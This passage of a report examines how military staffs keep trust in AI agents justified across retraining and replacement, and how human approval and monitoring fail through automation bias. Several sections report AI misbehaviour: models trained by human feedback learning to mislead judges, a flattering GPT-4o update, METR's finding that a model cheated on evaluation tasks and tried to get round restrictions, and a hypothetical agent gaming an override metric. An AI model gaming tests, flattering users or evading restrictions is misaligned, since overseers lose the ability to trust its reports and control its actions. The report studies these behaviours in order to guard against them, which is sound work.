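If officers under pressure accept most wrong advice, requiring a person to approve each action may not stop many errors. Witnesses raised this problem at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, telling members that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI informs (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer can approve a recommendation without having had the time or information to challenge it.

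The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. It lists none as representing the armed forces or a company that makes targeting software, so their testimony is better evidence of what informed critics fear than of how officers approve strikes.

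The checking rule supports their concern. An officer who has ten seconds and sees only the agent's own summary has almost no chance of catching an error, so the approval takes time and prevents almost no errors. It may even do harm if others see that a person has approved the action and skip their own checks.

Giving the officer more time would help only if the officer used it to look at other evidence. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with unlimited time still followed three-quarters of the wrong answers they received. A useful approval requirement would therefore name the independent source the officer must consult and allow time to consult it. The unit could then test the requirement by planting errors during exercises. If officers approve most of them, the approval isn't working as a check.

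### The Air Force's trial of AI-generated plans

In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, vendors and the service's own programmers used AI to choose aircraft and weapons for a given target and to generate courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to a commander. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who worked with the team behind the experiment, described the results to reporters that September. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an algorithm produced a course of action in 10 seconds, while a person took 16 minutes. The AI also produced more options.

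Not all of the AI's options would have worked. Some left out necessary factors, and in one case the AI proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Claude concluded that "for the foreseeable future" a person would have to judge whether each option was viable.

The speed figures leave out the time this judging takes. If reviewing an option takes 5 minutes and a share v of the options are workable, a staff needs about 5.2 ÷ v minutes on average to find a workable one. That is faster than a person's 16 minutes only if v is above about a third. With ten options, the staff would spend 50 minutes reviewing what the AI took less than two minutes to write. So a trial should report how many workable options a staff gets per hour, counting review time.

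People also write unworkable plans, especially in a hurry, but the calculation above assumes they never do, which biases it in their favor. In a fair trial, experts would therefore grade people's and the AI's plans without knowing which were which. If people's plans failed more often than the AI's, the case for using the AI would be strong even if its plans took a long time to review.

A simple automatic limit could have caught the infrared mistake, since checking an option against a table of which weapons work in which weather doesn't require a senior officer's judgment. Rules of this kind could remove many of the impossible options before anyone read them, leaving reviewers more time for mistakes that no table covers, such as a feasible plan that gives the enemy exactly what they want.

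### Plans and forecasts that nobody can check in advance

Pfaff argues that it makes sense to ask whether a classifier is reliable, but not whether a model that produces plans or estimates of enemy intent is, because no check can confirm that a plan is a good one. Nobody can know beforehand whether such a plan or estimate is right, and people may still disagree afterwards, since the best available plan can fail and a plan can succeed by coincidence.

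Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can help find, while a mystery has no objectively correct solution. For mysteries, he proposes judging how well the whole system of people, models, data and procedures fits its environment.

He divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is whether the system detects the relevant information and presents it clearly. Inferential fit is whether people and machine together produce plausible explanations that suit the context. Adaptive fit is whether the team decides in time and revises its beliefs in response to feedback. For the convoy, a staff would ask whether its picture of the river included the flood, whether anyone questioned the reason for going north, and how quickly the plan changed once someone saw the bridge. Commanders would ask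 such questions in every decision cycle and look for signs of drift.

Pfaff is right to judge the team as a whole, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that a good model and a capable person can perform worse together than the better of the two does alone. His questions also suit war, where the enemy changes the problem in response to attempts to solve it.

Pfaff's commentary offers no data and no way to score how well a staff and its agent fit together, so two commanders could watch the same staff and disagree. A staff that defers to its agent might even seem to fit well, because Pfaff wants "cognitive resonance between human users and machine outputs", and officers who accept everything the agent writes would show a lot of it.

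He also compares a fighting force to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. That is a poor standard for choosing targets, where a mistake can kill noncombatants, though it may be a fair one for winning a campaign.

Pfaff also gives up on reliability too early. A staff can score a series of forecasts about what an enemy will do, even though nobody can verify a single one. If an agent gives a 70 percent chance to each of 20 separate enemy moves, about 14 should happen. If only eight do, the agent is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated agent would get eight or fewer in less than one in a hundred such series. The score can mislead, though, because acting on a forecast can prevent what it predicts. If the brigade reinforces a crossing after the agent forecasts an attack there, the enemy may call off the attack, and a good forecast will be scored as a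 miss.

Exercises could also measure adaptive fit. Umpires could change one fact that a plan depends on, such as closing the bridge an hour after the convoy leaves, and time how long the staff take to notice and revise the plan. Running the same exercise with and without the agent would show whether it helps people adapt or leaves them attached to the first plan they were given.

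## Keeping trust justified when the agent is retrained or replaced

A staff's test results, exercise scores and daily checks describe one version of an agent in one set of conditions. When a developer retrains the agent, analysts keep the checking habits they learned with the old version, but the new version may fail in different situations. The team can therefore make more mistakes even if the new version is more accurate.

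### A better agent and a worse team

Suppose the brigade now uses the hypothetical imagery agent at dusk as well as by day. The agent makes 40 errors in every 1,000 labels, and 36 of them come at dusk, when long shadows distort the vehicles' outlines. The analysts know this, so they check every dusk label and catch all 36 errors. They don't check the daylight labels, so they miss the other four.

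The developer then retrains the agent on more dusk images. The new version makes only 30 errors per 1,000, but 20 of them are in daylight. The analysts still check only the dusk labels.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 labels | 40 | 30 |
| Errors at dusk, which analysts catch | 36 | 10 |
| Errors in daylight, which get through | 4 | 20 |
| Labels right before checking | 96% | 97% |
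| Labels right after checking | 99.6% | 98% |

The agent's accuracy has risen by one percentage point, but five times as many errors now get through. The analysts' trust was well calibrated before the update and is now miscalibrated, although they have changed nothing. If the developer announces only that accuracy has risen from 96 to 97 percent, the analysts have no reason to look again at the daylight labels and may even decide to check less.

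### What each kind of change does to the record

Retraining casts doubt on an agent's whole track record because it changes the numbers that determine the model's output, and the model uses many of the same numbers for every task. Extra training on dusk images can therefore change how the agent labels a truck at noon.

A new prompt changes the model's instructions but not those numbers. If a staff tells its planning agent to be brief, the agent may stop listing the assumptions that officers use to catch its mistakes. The old record still applies to tasks that use the old prompt.

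New tools change the mistakes an agent can make and their consequences. A planning agent with a calculator may add distances correctly but enter a wrong one. If it can also send messages, it may send a bad route to the convoy before an officer reads it. The agent's record from before it had these tools contains no evidence of how well it uses them.

New data can make a sound model give a wrong answer. If a staff adds a folder of engineers' reports to the documents its agent searches, the agent might cite an outdated one. An agent's past record can also stop being a reliable guide even when nobody has changed the software. When snow falls or the enemy changes its camouflage, an imagery agent is working in conditions it was never tested in.

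### How much of the old performance survives

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed experimentally in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse. They hired online workers to play a game with an AI called Marvin, which recommended whether to label each of 150 objects defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they chose to have the correct answer computed instead.

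Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through, its accuracy rose to 85 percent. For some workers, Marvin still made errors on the same kind of object. For others, it made errors on only some of those objects, such as small blue squares. For a third group, it made errors on objects it had previously got right.

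Updates that introduced no new kinds of error raised the teams' earnings. Teams whose updated AI made new kinds of error did worse than teams whose AI had not improved, because workers had to learn the new pattern of errors.

Workers in the game learned the result of each decision immediately. Analysts often don't, so relearning could take much longer in a headquarters. But the game may also exaggerate the problem, because Marvin's errors followed a simple rule. If an agent's errors have no pattern that people can learn, people have less useful knowledge to lose when the agent is updated.

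To measure this kind of disruption, Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right.

The old imagery agent got 960 labels right. Suppose the new version repeats the old version's four daylight errors, and the old version also made the new version's ten dusk errors. Then the other 16 of the new version's 30 errors are new, so both versions are right on 944 labels and the score is 944 ÷ 960, or 98.3 percent.

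That score makes a damaging update look harmless, because an accurate agent gets so many cases right that a few new errors hardly change the score. Bansal and colleagues also give a stricter definition, under which an update is compatible only if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusts the agent. The retrained imagery agent fails this test because all 16 new errors are in daylight labels, which the analysts trust. A unit should therefore keep a separate count of new errors in the work its people don't check.

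Ordinary retraining can produce much lower scores. The researchers trained simple models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, then trained new ones on 5,000. The new models were all better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 76 percent down to 40 percent. In the worst case, the new model got 60 percent of the cases wrong that the old one had got right. Few updates involve a 25-fold increase in data, so these figures probably overstate the usual loss of compatibility.

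Developers can reduce it by changing what they train for. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. The researchers added a second penalty that applies only to examples the old model got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples the old model got right.

A larger λ makes the new model keep more of the old one's correct answers. In the researchers' tests, this reduced accuracy only slightly up to a point, but very high compatibility could reduce it a lot. For the imagery agent, a buyer could ask the developer to give extra weight to daylight images that the old version labelled correctly.

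### Updates to language models

Language-model updates also turn right answers into wrong ones. *MUSCLE* (2024) found this in several updates, particularly those with only a small overall gain. The paper also tested an adapter, a small trained addition to the new model, which reduced the number of right answers that became wrong while mostly keeping the gains.

Recent commercial models have the same problem. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three OpenAI models on 900 benchmark questions, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

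| Update | Type of question | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Hard mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Hard mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
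| | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The first update raised all three averages, but the new model did reliably worse on 5 to 8 percent of the questions. These shares are probably higher than in ordinary work, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks where the models often got the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. Easier tests would have shown less change in either direction.

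The second update scored lower on following instructions almost entirely because of formatting. When the scoring allowed small differences in format, the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. An officer might not notice a stray heading in a reply, but it could cause a program that reads the agent's output and places unit symbols on a map to fail.

It would help to know in advance which answers an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared several possible warning signs on small, openly available models and found that none worked best across all tasks and updates. The new model's confidence was the most useful sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Measures of the difference between the two versions more often added useful information for harder mathematics and code.

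Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest cases back to the old model. The brigade could do something similar without any prediction by using the old imagery agent in daylight and the new one at dusk. Together, the two would make 14 errors per 1,000, and only four would get through the usual dusk checks. This is better than using either version alone. But for less obvious patterns, a unit would need the warning signs, which require access to a model's internal calculations. Customers who use a commercial model over a network don't usually have that access.

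### When training spoils the evidence

An update can also raise an agent's score without making it better at its job. Suppose the developer retrains the imagery agent to reduce the number of labels that analysts override. In an area where 2 percent of vehicles are military, analysts check the 680 "military" labels in every 10,000 and override the 490 that are wrong. They override none of the "civilian" labels because they don't check them.

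The agent could earn a perfect score by labelling every vehicle "civilian". Overrides would fall from 490 to zero, but the number of military vehicles it missed would rise from 10 to 200. Training could produce this behaviour without any intention to deceive, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. A falling override rate would therefore no longer be evidence that the agent has improved.

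Human approval has the same weakness as a training target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, developers ask people to compare a language model's answers and then train the model to produce more of what those people prefer. Wen and colleagues tested this method in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), giving people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training made the models' answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

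Those models were small by today's standards, and judges with more time might have caught more errors. But OpenAI had a related problem with a commercial product in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. The update had done well in standard tests and a trial with users, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. A staff testing an updated agent should therefore take seriously an experienced analyst's complaint that the agent behaves oddly, even if its scores have gone up.

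Agents that carry out long tasks can also raise their scores by exploiting the test. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests.

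| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same attempts. A buyer who sees a single score therefore needs to know how the testers detected cheating and how they scored it.

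A later version that cheats less in tests could be more honest or just harder to catch. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour too. METR warned that if future models show far fewer problems, they may have learned to evade detection. METR evaluated the model under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI reviewed METR's account, but METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

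A new version may also go beyond what its users have authorised. According to METR, the incidents OpenAI reported with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to get round restrictions. A customer satisfied with an earlier version might have assumed its successor would respect the same limits. After every update, units need to test whether the agent still respects its limits, separately from testing its accuracy. They also need to enforce the important limits with software outside the agent.

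### A procedure for updates

Testers need to know that an update has happened before they can test it. The developer or the unit should record the model version, training data, prompt, tools, document collection and settings. If a company hosts the model, the unit depends on the company for this information. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small check of several versions of Anthropic's Claude. One version wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the company's systems, but chance could also explain the result, because models can answer the same request differently each time.

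The unit should then rerun the cases that earlier versions got wrong, along with examples of its most important work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of such cases and running it whenever the model, prompt, search method or main documents change. The imagery agent's set would include the combine harvester it once labelled "military". Some cases should stay hidden from the developer, who might otherwise train the agent to pass them.

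Testers should compare the agent's old and new versions case by case and run each case several times. Xu and Wu cite research on small models in which a single run missed 42 percent of the questions whose results had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25 percent of those whose results hadn't.

Next, the unit can run the new version beside the old one on real work, without showing its output to the analysts. When there are only two labels and the versions disagree, one of them must be wrong. In the dusk example, the versions disagree on 42 of the 1,000 labels. Only the old version got 26 of these wrong, and only the new one got the other 16 wrong. The staff can find every new error by checking those 42 vehicles against another source. They would not find the 14 errors that both versions made, so they also need to check a random sample of the cases where the versions agree.

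Comparing two versions of a planning agent takes more work, because they will almost never write identical plans. Staff would have to compare the routes, units and assumptions in each plan and ignore differences in wording.

Before the switch, analysts need a briefing on where the new version fails, with examples they can practise on. They should hear that the new version is better at dusk and worse in daylight, and see some of the 16 vehicles it now mislabels. If they hear only about the improvement, they may relax their dusk checks without adding daylight checks.

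The unit should also restore checks it had dropped. If 800 of every 1,000 labels are in daylight, the agent's daylight error rate has risen from 0.5 to 2.5 percent. The brigade might check 300 daylight labels at random and go back to the old version if it finds five or more errors. If the checks catch every error, the brigade has an 87 percent chance of finding that many with the retrained agent, compared with less than 2 percent if the daylight error rate had not changed. At 44 random checks a day, checking 300 labels would take about a week.

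Reverting to an old version requires a working copy of it, with its prompts and settings. Companies retire old models on published schedules, so a military buyer may need a contract that guarantees access for longer. Reverting can also introduce new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether documents match a search. With one prompt, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the old model's correct judgements, but going back lost 21.8 percent of the new model's. A unit should therefore decide whether to revert before its people have adapted their work to the new version.

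This procedure takes time, though less with practice. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio adapted its prompts to a new model by rerunning tests and correcting the prompts that failed. By the company's own account, the first attempt took a couple of months, and a more structured method later cut this to a couple of weeks. A military unit would also have to retrain people. For a minor change to a low-risk task, the unit might need to rerun only the tests the agent failed before, plus a few extra checks. An agent that acts on its own should work with one level less authority until it has passed the full procedure.

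### Changing a fighter's software between flights

DARPA's AI dogfights with the X-62A, a modified F-16, show how a team can change an agent often without relying on the record of its earlier versions. According to DARPA, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. That averages about 4,800 lines per flight, so experience from one flight may have been a poor guide to the next.

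The team trained the AI agents in simulation before flying them. After the first flights, DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. Those differences are a good reason to also test updates in real conditions. In the dogfights, the team began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to attacks, and the two aircraft eventually came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

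Safety pilots were aboard throughout and could switch the AI off, though DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. Because they could take over at once, the team could learn from a version of the AI that had little record of its own. The safety pilot was also a faster fallback than reinstalling earlier software in flight.

These flights are weaker evidence about trust. The test pilots worked closely with the engineers who made the changes, whereas a squadron might receive an update with a page of notes. The published figures also don't show whether the pilots adjusted their expectations correctly after each change, or whether the newest software flew better than the previous version.

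### Replacing Claude in Pentagon systems

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace a family of models while people were using it in military operations. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and the Maven Smart System relied on it. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using the models for all lawful purposes.

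After talks failed, Hegseth announced on 27 February that the department would phase out Anthropic's products within six months. In early March it formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. A memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove the products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The department would consider exceptions only for critical work with no alternative, and only with a plan to reduce the risk.

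Estimates of how long the change would take varied widely. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, one contractor said recertifying the affected systems could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the defence contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

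Maven contained prompts and workflows that its maker, Palantir, had built with Claude, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company would have to rebuild parts of the software to replace Claude. Staff also stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and some went back to doing such tasks by hand in Excel. Another contractor complained that career IT staff "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The operators' comfort came from using Claude, so it was not evidence of how well another model would perform.

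On 10 September, Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites several people who said that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. Some of the BBC's sources also described Claude as part of Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account.

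The change took a little over seven months, well under Saunders's estimate. He may have been too pessimistic, or the department may have shortened its usual process. The public reports do not describe the tests that the new models passed or any comparison of their errors with Claude's, so readers cannot tell whether the department saved time by gathering less evidence.

Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. Neither preference nor speed shows which model makes fewer mistakes or where those mistakes occur. In the March report, a contractor had said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. That is only one person's impression, but a tester could check it in an afternoon.

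Michael also argues that the Pentagon should never have depended on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. Having several models ready makes it easier to fall back on another when an update fails. But each model needs its own test record, and analysts must know which model produced each output.

The dispute also raised the question of who controls updates. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, although a California court had ruled for Anthropic in a related case in August. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates to its software. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after deployment. Anthropic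 has challenged the ruling. Any company that trains a model has some power over later versions, so a military customer needs to control when it installs them.

### Whether people and agents can learn together

In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, a paper from the US Air Force Academy and George Mason University, de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) propose that people and agents continuously adapt their beliefs and behaviour to each other as they work. An agent that detected too much trust might lower the person's expectations, and one that detected too little might try to repair that trust. They acknowledge that this needs new models and measures.

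They also describe an experiment that shows why such adjustment is difficult. People supervised four drones with software that identified targets. In one version, one drone was right 70 percent of the time and the other three were always right. People who knew this trusted the faulty drone least and checked it most, but they also checked the three perfect drones more than people did when all four were perfect. After an update that damages one function, analysts might likewise waste time checking functions that still work. Fighter pilots in a similar experiment did not appear to spread their distrust this way, so the effect may depend on experience or the task.

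*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a person and an agent learning from each other. The model tracks the person's expertise, the agent's competence, their shared understanding, trust, the agent's authority and the person's workload. In the model, the agent's authority grows with trust and shared understanding and shrinks as the situation becomes more uncertain.

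Maathuis and Cools simulated a person and an agent spending an hour planning a fictional cyber attack on air defences in a coastal city. The team weighed the military advantage against the harm to civilians. For 30 minutes, the person and the agent both improved, and the agent gained authority. Trust then collapsed faster than the oversight process could reduce the agent's authority in an orderly way, and the expected military advantage turned negative.

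The simulation is a useful warning that trust and authority can change at different speeds. It isn't evidence that co-learning works, because the researchers chose the equations and starting values themselves. In practice, basing authority on measured accuracy would be safer than using the simulation's rule, under which an operator who trusts a poor agent too much would give it more authority.

There is very little evidence from soldiers. Maathuis and Cools cite a study of soldiers' opinions about working with such systems in route clearance. They also cite an experiment with a simulated search-and-rescue robot, in which structured co-learning improved people's understanding of the robot but not necessarily the team's performance. Bansal and colleagues, whose experiment comes closest to measuring how an update affects a team, used online workers and an artificial game.

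An agent that keeps learning during operations also never builds up much of a record. If its behaviour changes every day, each day's random checks cover a version that the staff will no longer use the next day. If it learns from what its operators approve, it may simply become better at winning their approval.

It would be safer to keep the working version fixed during operations while the agent collects corrections. Developers could then retrain it between missions and put the new version through the update procedure. The agent would learn more slowly, which matters when the enemy also adapts. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, calls for faster feedback between service members and the companies that build their systems, and for clear authority over those systems throughout their lives. He also expects most future US operations to have poor connectivity or none.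 Two brigades might then run different versions of the same agent for weeks, and a warning from one brigade could mislead the other unless every output carries a version number.

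## Recognising and correcting blind reliance

A brigade can test its agent, train its analysts and sample their work, and still find after a few quiet months that the analysts accept whatever the agent produces. Reliance is blind when nothing an analyst sees could lead them to reject the agent's output. It can go unnoticed for a long time because careful and careless analysts get different results only when the agent is wrong, and a good agent is rarely wrong.

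### Why people stop looking

People monitor automation less closely when its performance is steady. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave 24 volunteers a simplified flight simulation. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The software caught a constant share of faults for some volunteers, either 87.5 or 56.25 percent, and switched between those rates every ten minutes for others. Volunteers whose software had a changing rate noticed about 80 percent of the faults it missed, while those whose software had a constant rate noticed only about a third. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the faults the software missed.

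So the volunteers could do the monitoring, but they had three tasks and took attention from the one that seemed to need it least. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that this can be sensible, and that a missed fault proves complacency only if the person checked the system less often than its record justified. An analyst who rarely opens images that the invented imagery agent labels "civilian" may be using their time well, since 99.9 percent of those labels are right in an area with few military vehicles.

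Some people rely on automation even with contrary evidence in front of them, which a sensible division of time doesn't explain. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated mission, some with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very good but not perfect. Students without the aid responded to 97 percent of the key events. Students with it responded to only 59 percent of the same events when the aid failed to announce them. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65 percent of the time.

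Rare errors are also easier to miss, even for someone who is looking for them. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in simulated baggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30 percent when only one bag in a hundred did, because people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) replied that many of these misses were slips of the hand, which people in a similar task corrected when they had the chance. But in a later, more realistic baggage search by Wolfe's group, letting people correct their answers did not remove the problem. Only about one in a thousand of the imagery agent's "civilian" labels is applied to a military vehicle, which makes these errors rarer than the targets in any of these experiments.

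Adding a second person doesn't reliably help, because each may leave the work to the other. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong recommendations. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong recommendations, but not how often they missed events. In 2023, Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch had 42 people inspect pictures of circuit boards. Half of the people worked after a robot had supposedly inspected the same boards. Near the end, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of the five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched about as much of each board for about as long, so those who followed the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention.

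People who use AI for months may also lose the skill they need to disagree with it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths 28.4 percent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Pilots' skills fade at different rates. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their hand-flying mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without automation or recognising an instrument failure. An analyst's work is more like those mental tasks than like handling the controls.

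### Whether a better agent makes people worse at catching errors

All of these causes suggest that people become less able to catch an agent's remaining errors as it becomes more reliable. Fewer errors may still get through, because the agent's error rate can fall faster than the share of errors that people miss rises. This happens in Wolfe's figures if each hidden tool is treated as an agent error.

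| Errors per 1,000 outputs | Share that people miss | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 |

People became more than four times as likely to miss an error, but the number of errors that got through fell by over 90 percent. A better agent leads to more missed errors only if people's checking collapses, as it did when the planning agent's staff stopped checking altogether. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and analysts catch 70 percent, so three get through. If retraining halves the errors to five, more than three will get through only if the analysts' catch rate drops below 40 percent.

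These counts weight all errors equally. An update that corrects ten mislabelled tractors and leaves one mislabelled launcher looks excellent, but the brigade is worse off if analysts had been catching the mislabelled launchers and no longer do.

The laboratory evidence for the general pattern is fairly strong. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that as automation took over more of a task, people did better in routine work and worse when the automation failed. The losses grew sharply once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, which is a reason to worry more about agents that recommend strikes than about agents that sort images. But Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) did not find the same trade-off in simulator studies with licensed nuclear plant operators. Experienced crews in a rich working environment may have ways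 of noticing trouble that students in laboratory experiments lack. A commander would have to measure whether a brigade headquarters working overnight is more like the control room or the laboratory.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it.

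Patriot's computer classifies each radar track from its speed, height and path. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004), it classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class covered missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working. The battery, still waiting for communications equipment, had no direct link to the wider air picture. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. It also found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

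Automatic fire played a larger part in the second shoot-down. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that after the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby so that nothing would fire until a person acted. On 2 April the system showed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

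In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's friend-or-foe identification had worked poorly, that the batteries had too little information about nearby friendly aircraft, and that the operating procedures were largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. Those procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the actual war brought nine missile engagements and about 41,000 allied sorties. The board noted that with so many friendly aircraft in view of so many radars, even a very unlikely misclassification would eventually happen. This is the same base-rate problem as with the "military" labels, except that here a misclassification could lead to an automatic launch.

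John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, investigated the crews' part at the Army's request. He found uncritical trust in the automation that began at levels of the Army well above the crews. Tests had shown the system misclassifying tracks, but the Army had neither fixed the fault nor taught operators to expect it. Training consisted largely of drills, which rewarded fast responses and gave crews little practice in judging doubtful tracks. Hawley wanted the Army to make training longer and harder and to reconsider which decisions to automate. In 2017 he was still arguing that the Army had not solved the problem.

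The crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute to decide and no second source of information. Their only independent check was to wait, which would have risked their own lives if the computer was right, so it would be unfair to call them lazy.

### What the *Vincennes* crew did with correct data

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis radar and weapons control system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's crew believed they were firing at an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter.

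Some writers treat this as a classic case of over-reliance. Peter Singer, in *Wired for War* (2009), argues that the ship's displays showed the aircraft with the symbol of a hostile fighter, and that none of the sailors was willing to challenge the computer, although other evidence pointed to an airliner.

The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports almost the opposite reading. The ship's recorded data showed Flight 655 climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had transmitted a military code. The military code may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the flight had just left, because the operator had not moved the point his equipment was monitoring. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress during a gunfight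 with Iranian boats, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the air attack they expected.

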